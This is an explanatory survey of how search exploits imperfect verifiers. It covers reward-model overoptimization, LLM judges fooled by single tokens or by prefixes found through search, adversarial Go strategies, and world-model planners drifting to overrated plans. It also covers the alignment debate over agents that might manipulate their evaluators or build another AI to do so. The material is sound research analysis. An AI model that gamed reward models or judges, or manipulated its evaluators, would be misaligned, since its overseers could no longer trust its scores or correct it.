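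The order can reverse with a larger budget or a different kind of image model. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) tested whether a search does better by continuing from its own finished images than by restarting from fresh noise. At about 65,000 passes on ImageNet, continuing gave a preference score of 52.01 and restarting gave 47.94. On face images, continuing improved both the optimized score and an independent one at every budget tested.

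*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) studied a model that builds an image in stages, so a search can drop a poor image early. Beam search, which keeps the most promising unfinished candidates at each stage, used computation much more efficiently than random search.

### Following a verifier's gradient

If the verifier is a neural network, a searcher can follow its gradient, just as an attacker follows a classifier's. Ma and colleagues tried this on ImageNet. Each gradient step took roughly three times as much computation as an ordinary trial. The gradient search improved faster at first but had no clear advantage over local search as the amount of computation grew.

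Using gradients also carries a greater risk of producing adversarial images. In *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a classifier's gradient to steer an image model towards a chosen class. One version used the same classifier to pick the best of several results, while the other used a second classifier. A third classifier, not used in the search, measured how often the final image belonged to the chosen class.

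| Images to choose from | Same classifier picks | Second classifier picks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 35.8% | 49.2% |

With a single classifier, the gradient can produce images that exploit the classifier's errors, and selection then favours the images that exploit them most. A second classifier is less likely to make the same errors. It may also have been better at choosing images, since the two classifiers worked at different resolutions. Even with one classifier, accuracy kept rising with the number of images, so exploitation reduced the benefit of the search but did not eliminate it.

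### Discarding unfinished solutions

In mathematics, the independent measure can be exact, because a final answer is right or wrong. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling on 7-billion-parameter language models in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. At each step, the beam search generated eight continuations of every partial solution it had kept, and a trained verifier selected which to develop further. One kind of verifier estimated the chance of reaching the correct answer, and another assessed whether each step was right.

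The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. With one solution per problem, beam search was ahead, by more than 20 percentage points in some tests. With 32 solutions, it was behind by about 5 to 30 points. The comparison favoured beam search, because both methods produced the same number of finished solutions but beam search used more computation to generate continuations it later discarded.

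Most of the failures came from the verifier. In 77% to 89% of the unsuccessful searches with the first kind of verifier, at least one step included partial solutions that could still lead to the correct answer, but the verifier rejected all of them. Repeated sampling avoids this problem because its attempts are independent, while a search that builds on earlier results keeps both its partial progress and the verifier's mistakes.

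The problem was worse for harder questions. On the hardest level of one test set, the same search went from 7.0 points ahead with one solution to 23.9 points behind with 32.

Coverage overstates how well repeated sampling works, though, because it assumes someone can recognize a correct solution among the 32. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language-model judge chose the final answer to open-ended questions. Best-of-N sampling still improved consistently with the number of candidates. Beam search also improved with a larger budget, but it didn't always beat a single answer written without search.

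### Reward models

A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimization by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, searched for answers that a proxy scored highly, and then scored those answers with the gold model.

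The two search methods were best-of-N sampling, with up to 60,000 answers per prompt, and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights a little at a time to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both used only the proxy's scores.

The researchers measured how far each method had moved the distribution of answers by its KL divergence from the original. For best-of-N sampling, this is

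$$K = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is about 10 for 60,000 answers. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gold score under best-of-N followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each proxy. True quality therefore rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$, then falls, and is back where it started at twice that distance. The proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

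Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for lucky noise, and the average gain in quality is a fixed share of the gain in score,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

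If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real, so the gain never turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping.

Reinforcement learning builds each update on the last, but it didn't end up with worse answers than sampling. At the same proxy score, its answers at first had lower gold-model scores than sampling's, but those scores later peaked higher. The two methods had different computing budgets, and comparing them at equal KL divergence wouldn't be fair either, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model for the same improvement.

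Later experiments confirm that independent sampling alone can over-optimize a reward model. In *APLOT* (2025), the gold scores for several reward models levelled off or fell once $K$ passed 2, equivalent to choosing from only about 19 answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models with up to 405 answers per prompt. The standard model's chosen answers had the highest proxy scores of the three but the lowest gold scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quality eventually fell further when the proxy and gold models disagreed more.

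Sampling finds answers that a reward model overrates, although it almost never fools an image classifier, because each sample is a complete answer rather than noise added to pixels. The answers vary in length, style and other broad features that a reward model may misjudge. In best-of-N sampling, any overrating also raises an answer's chance of being chosen, so no sample has to cross a distant decision boundary.

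More data makes a reward model harder to over-optimize, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the true gain for a simple model in which the qualities of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

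Here $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit applies to any way of choosing answers, sequential or not. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, searching harder can't raise the limit, because the data contain too little information about which answers are better.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

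### Language models as judges

A language model can also act as the evaluator, following written grading instructions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness in such judges when a training run collapsed. They were using reinforcement learning to train a model on reasoning problems, with a judge comparing each response to the correct answer and answering yes or no. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening phrase such as "Solution", and the judge kept accepting them.

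The researchers then tried ten such answers on many judges. The answers included a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock phrases in several languages. The table shows the percentage of the time each judge accepted these answers as correct on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average of the ten answers | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
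| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Retrained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This test involved no search. Finding an error this common takes neither a gradient nor thousands of queries, so the reinforcement learning run probably found it easily.

To retrain the judge in the last row, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences of solutions, all labelled as wrong, to its training data. The judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. But the researchers had chosen the ten test answers to fool other judges, and a search aimed at the new one might find different weaknesses.

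Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, searched for weaknesses in a judge. They used a benchmark where GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference model's, and entered a "model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every instruction. Constant answers that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of the comparisons. A handwritten answer that exploited the layout of the judge's instructions won 76.8% after the benchmark's adjustment for length.

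A search for a string of tokens to put in front of this answer raised the win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. Each of the search's 384 steps changed the string at random and kept the version that worked best on ten other instructions. The search used the judge's replies but not the judge's weights. The researchers didn't give independent sampling the same budget, so the result doesn't show how much the search gained from keeping improvements. Most of the win rate came from the handwritten answer, and an optimized string without it was ineffective.

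An exploit can be harder to notice than a constant answer. Wahi reports that revising a prompt in a working system raised a judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge favored, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not improve.

Better judges may make exploits harder to find, or harder to notice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained language models against judges that reason before scoring. These models scored well with both those judges and a stronger independent judge, while models trained against judges that don't reason scored badly with the independent judge. However, the first group's scores from the independent judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. At that point, the models may have learned to write better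 answers or found a strategy that fools both judges.

### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves. The rules are fixed, so the search can work out exactly what position each move leads to, but the evaluation of that position is learned and can be wrong. An opponent can therefore win by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges. The result of the game provides a check on KataGo's evaluations that doesn't depend on the network.

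FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a neural network that the group's researchers trained to beat the Go program KataGo. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The network won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and its strategy also worked against two other strong programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

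A player that chose moves at random would almost never beat KataGo, so the trained opponent must have learned something useful. But this comparison doesn't show how much of its success came from gradual training and how much from the large number of strategies it tried. A second search that tried the same number of independently drawn strategies would separate the two.

Letting KataGo search further ahead made it harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness. The attack still worked when KataGo made up to 10 million visits to possible positions before each move, far more than it needs for superhuman play. FAR.AI had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because they are trained to beat opponents.

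### Plans based on a learned model

Unlike a Go program, most planners don't have exact rules. They may have to predict each plan's outcome with a learned model of the world, and a search can then favour plans whose outcomes the model overestimates.

Suppose a planner chooses between familiar plans, which have a true value of 1, and strange plans, which have a true value of 0. The model's predictions are right on average for both kinds, with a standard error of 0.1 for familiar plans and 1 for strange ones. If the planner compares one plan of each kind, it chooses the familiar one about 84% of the time. If it compares 1,000 of each, the highest prediction is about 1.3 among the familiar plans and 3.2 among the strange ones, so it almost always chooses a worthless plan. This happens even with independent sampling, and following the model's gradient could find large errors with fewer trials.

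One protection is to keep the search close to plans that resemble the training data. Zhang and colleagues did this for a planner finding routes through large simulated mazes. A diffusion model proposed complete routes, and a verifier, written by hand from the maze's layout, penalized points inside walls. The verifier had no learned errors to exploit, but a good score still didn't guarantee a successful route. The researchers therefore alternated steps along the verifier's gradient with steps that pulled the route back towards those the diffusion model had learned. Combined with a wider search over many routes, this succeeded more than 90% of the time and used less computation than best-of-N sampling.

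They used the same approach to control simulated robots, with a learned evaluator that predicts the future reward of each action. Averaged over nine tasks, the approach scored 86.1 in the simulator, close to the 86.6 of the best method trained specifically for such tasks. The search therefore didn't exploit the evaluator's errors enough to spoil the robots' actual performance. The diffusion model limited the scope for such exploitation by keeping the actions close to recorded behaviour, where the evaluator's predictions are likely to be most accurate.

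## The argument from adversarial inputs to planning agents

A planning agent considers possible courses of action, predicts where each would lead, and carries out the one that its evaluator scores highest. Several writers on AI safety argue that such an agent will do to its evaluator what an attacker does to an image classifier. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A learned evaluator scores ordinary plans accurately.
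2. It badly overrates some unusual plans.
3. Those plans are so rare that random sampling would almost never produce one.
4. A capable agent searches step by step for plans with higher scores.
5. The agent therefore finds an overrated plan and carries it out.

The rarity of overrated plans explains how an evaluator could pass ordinary tests and still fail once an agent searches against it. Rarity does not make the agent more likely to find such a plan. If overrated plans were common, independent sampling would find them too, as best-of-N sampling does with reward models.

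### Versions of the argument

Zack Davis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2024 that a function can evaluate nearly all natural inputs correctly and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search, because the search produces inputs unlike the natural ones. He based this argument on image classifiers, but he thinks better training may remove many of their errors. His evidence is an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who attacked adversarially trained classifiers with image changes of up to 30 in L2 length, or about 20 brightness steps per pixel value. The changes that caused errors in these classifiers also altered what people saw in a brief glimpse, while random changes of the same length had no effect on people. This suggests that people partly shared the errors that remained after adversarial training.

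In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that building an agent to maximize an evaluator's output gives the agent a reason to look for plans that the evaluator overrates. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator able to withstand the agent it judges, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was somewhat smarter than the agent.

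FAR.AI's version, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, concerns training as well as planning. Most proposals for aligning a powerful "main" system rely on helper models to train or check it, and the main system may exploit the helpers' errors. The risk depends on whether the main system gains anything by doing so and on how able it is to do it. The researchers gave these subjective ratings:

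| How developers use the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted human oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

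The adversary here need not be a clever planner. Ordinary gradient descent exploits a reward model whenever doing so raises the reward.

### Plans compared with pictures

Random noise fails to find errors near photographs mainly because photographs have so many dimensions, but some plans have very few. A robot's plan might consist of 25 two-dimensional movements, which is only 50 numbers. By the flat-boundary formula, a random change ten times as long as the distance to the nearest error would reach an error about 24% of the time. Errors could still be rare in such a small space, but for reasons other than its dimension.

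An agent that writes its plans in words has many more to choose from. Turner expects evaluator errors to cause little trouble when an agent chooses between a few simple actions, but serious trouble when an action can be three paragraphs of English. As with token suffixes, however, we can't infer from the number of possible texts what share of them the evaluator overrates.

An agent also has no perturbation budget, so it can choose any plan it can describe. FAR.AI reported in 2023 that no effective defence against such unrestricted inputs existed outside toy settings. But a small perturbation is useful to an attacker because people don't notice it, while a plan that differs greatly from ordinary ones may attract attention.

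Salvatore and colleagues offer some evidence that learned models accept far more inputs than they should. They collected images that a network assigned to a class with over 90% confidence, then estimated how many independent directions the images varied in. For a standard ImageNet network, the estimate was over 130,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one kind of thing. For a CLIP encoder, the images matching a nonsense string varied in as many directions as those matching "a photo of a bedroom".

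The researchers warn that alignment over all possible text and images may be harder still. But they found the accepted images by gradient ascent from random noise, which already varies in every direction, so some of the measured dimensions may come from the starting points. A set can also extend in every direction and still fill a negligible share of the space. The result, which concerns images rather than plans, supports the claim that a model can accept many inputs unlike its training data, but it doesn't show how common those inputs are.

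### When longer planning gives worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested the step from search to overrated plans directly. Their planners controlled simulated robots with the help of a world model, a network that predicts the state that a sequence of actions will lead to. Each plan's score was its predicted cost, which measures how far the predicted final state is from a picture of the goal. The main planner, the cross-entropy method, works as follows:

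1. Draw 300 random sequences of actions.
2. Predict the final state for each sequence and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, and fit a new random distribution to them.
4. Draw the next 300 sequences from that distribution, and repeat for 30 rounds.

The planner uses no gradients. It receives 9,000 scores per problem and builds each round on the last. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in the simulator, which showed whether the search had found a solution and then lost it. In two of the three tasks below, the robot must pass through a door between two rooms, and in the third an arm must move a cube.

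| Task | Success at the best round | Success after 30 rounds | Share of solved problems later lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 7% |

Over the full search, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200. On the Wall task, the success rate peaked after 11 rounds and fell to 28% after 60.

The last column of the table makes the decline look worse than it was, because it compares the final plan with every earlier one. On Cube, the search solved 152 of 200 problems in at least one round, but no single round solved more than about 136, and the last solved 127. The search found many solutions and then lost them. On Wall, the decline is clear, from about 83 of 148 problems to 58.

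Longer search sometimes did less damage than this. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none.

These results show that a search using only scores can move from a good plan to an overrated one. The researchers did not test 9,000 independent sequences, so we can't conclude that the overrated plans were too rare for sampling to find.

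### What the agent can learn about its evaluator

If the evaluator is a network on the agent's own computer, the agent may be able to use its gradient. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) warns that planners often do badly with this access, because following the gradient often leads to sequences of actions unlike any in the training data, and the world model's errors then build up from one predicted state to the next.

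Developers can withhold part of the gradient from the optimizer. The planner in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) uses the slope of the prediction with respect to each action but leaves out its slope with respect to the preceding state. The optimizer then cannot improve its score by shifting the predicted states in directions to which the network is unreasonably sensitive. However, the planner no longer follows the true gradient of its objective.

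An agent can learn much less from a human evaluator. In the earlier calculation, reaching an alignment of 0.1 on a photograph took about 4,700 scores. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 98 eight-hour days. The agent would also usually learn less from a bare approval or refusal than from a score.

An agent could avoid this limit by learning to predict the person's judgements and searching against its own prediction. Turner's argument assumes an agent that can do this. But the agent would then find errors in its prediction that the person may not share. Similarly, image perturbations found on one network often failed to work on another, although searching over several networks at once helped.

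Access helps the search little unless the score also rises on the way to an overrated plan, as it did on the Wall task. If an evaluator gave every unusual plan the same low score, apart from a few isolated errors, the search would have no rising scores to follow toward those errors. The search may also reach a good plan that no other plan outscores. Turner points out that if scores have a maximum, some good plans may reach it, and the outcome then depends on how many bad plans also reach it and how the agent breaks ties.

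### Useless plans and harmful ones

The overrated plans that Tian and colleagues found were useless. One left the robot on the wrong side of the wall, and another dropped the cube far from its target. Most of the measured cases with reward models and language-model judges were similar, with high scores for answers that were empty, padded or irrelevant.

An agent can overrate a plan because it predicts the wrong outcome, or because it predicts the outcome correctly but misjudges how good it is. A plan based on a wrong prediction usually fails to do what the agent intended. This can still be dangerous, for example if the agent is driving a car, but the error doesn't make the agent better at causing harm. An agent that only misjudges the outcome can be fully competent at bringing about something bad. The robot experiments concern wrong predictions, so they provide little evidence about this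 more serious case.

Turner expects harm because a long plan in the real world can influence the evaluator's judgement. The plan might include a message designed to persuade the evaluator, or instructions for building another AI to do the persuading. He suggests that if building the other AI takes fewer steps than persuading the evaluator directly, many more plans of a given length will include it, so an agent that picked at random among the top-rated plans would probably pick one that builds the AI.

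This counting argument assumes the agent is equally likely to choose any top-rated plan. A real search starts at some point and moves through plans it can generate, so the number of plans of each kind doesn't determine which it reaches first. The agent would also have to be able to carry out a manipulative plan, and its evaluator would have to fail to detect the manipulation.

### Agents with values of their own

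Turner doesn't conclude that all planning agents are unsafe. He imagines a mother who can make her child want either to do whatever she would rate as hard work or to work hard. As the child grows cleverer, the first motive gives the child a reason to look for behaviour that she overrates. A child who wants to work hard gains nothing by fooling her. That child still evaluates plans, but a high rating is not the goal.

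Such an agent might still misjudge its own plans, but Turner replies that it would try to avoid doing so. If it cares about producing diamonds and can foresee that searching through every conceivable plan would turn up one that fools it, it will expect that search to produce fewer diamonds and won't run it. It would consider a few sensible plans instead, as people do. Turner accepts that someone else could still feed it misleading information.

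Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that considering only two or three plans isn't inherently safe. Those plans are not random, so their safety depends on the process that produced them. If that process has already selected strongly for the wrong thing, choosing between its last few candidates does little to help.

Shah also argued that wrongly learned values would bring the problem back. A trainer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones might reward an agent for putting the picture in front of a camera. The agent could come to value pictures of diamonds, and it would then pursue them with all its ability. Shah says that comparing the two designs requires weighing the risk that an agent tricks its evaluator against the risk that training gives it the wrong values.

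Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made the related point that an agent and its programmer can see the same plan differently. Suppose the programmer wants diamonds, but the agent's idea of a diamond is slightly different. The agent may believe it has found a brilliant way to make diamonds, while the programmer sees it exploiting an error. Leaving the programmer out of the description makes this conflict harder to see but doesn't remove it. Byrnes thought Turner's objections applied mainly to simple evaluators that nobody updates and that are applied to a very large space of plans.

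Turner answered that values can be imperfect without causing disaster. A person who likes sweets has many separate habits and impulses involving them, and would still like sweets after losing one. Shah, however, was worried about acquiring a wrong value rather than losing part of a right one. After talking to Byrnes, Turner clarified that his criticism covers agents whose main or only aim is a high evaluation, so it does not apply to someone who picks the most enjoyable of five plans for the day.

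Wei Dai, a participant in the same discussions, doubted that good values and limited search are enough. People have their own values and consider few plans, yet they still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does. Turner attributed most such cases to people who spread the ideas for their own purposes, but said the example of religions had made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed.

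This debate rests on thought experiments. Turner's distinction weakens the argument from adversarial inputs, because an agent that isn't trying to maximize its evaluator's output has less reason to search for the evaluator's errors. His critics are right that this leaves unsolved the problem of giving the agent the intended values. Experiments on noise and attacks have little bearing on that problem, since they measure how search exploits a fixed model, not which values training produces.

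### Limiting the search, the plans or the errors

Stopping a search early can prevent some failures. On the Wall task, stopping at the best round would have raised the success rate from 39% to 56%. But it is hard to tell when to stop, because the predicted cost barely distinguished plans that had gone wrong from those that still worked. Searching less can also miss better plans. Dai adds that an agent that searches less may lose out to a competitor's agent that searches more.

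Another option is to keep candidates close to ordinary plans. Tian and colleagues limited each action to the range in the training data. The success rate after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 52% on Wall but fell from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. On Cube, hardly any actions had been outside the range before the limit, and the overrated plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Imitating recorded behaviour keeps an agent even closer to ordinary plans, but FAR.AI notes that pure imitation reaches only about human performance.

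Tian and colleagues had more success with a consistency check. Their world models predict one state for every five actions. A small additional network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them, rather than the individual actions, because many different sequences could link the same two states. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions don't add up to the estimate. This raised success on Wall to 76% and added at most 3.1% to the planning time. Because the check only tests whether the actions and predicted states agree, it can't detect when the evaluator wrongly rates a correctly predicted outcome as good.

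Developers can also retrain the model on what the search finds. The method in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* takes the action sequences that the planner proposes, corrects the predicted trajectories and trains the world model on them. The corrections depend on finding out what the actions really lead to, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible before the agent acts if the plan takes years or can't be undone.

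Retraining a plan evaluator also requires someone to judge how good each plan is. Adversarial training on images avoids this by assuming that a slightly altered image keeps its label, but a small change can turn a good plan into a bad one. Dai points out that asking people about each plan would be slow and expensive, and that people can be fooled too. FAR.AI adds that even if people correct a reward model throughout training, the main system may find new errors faster than people can fix them.
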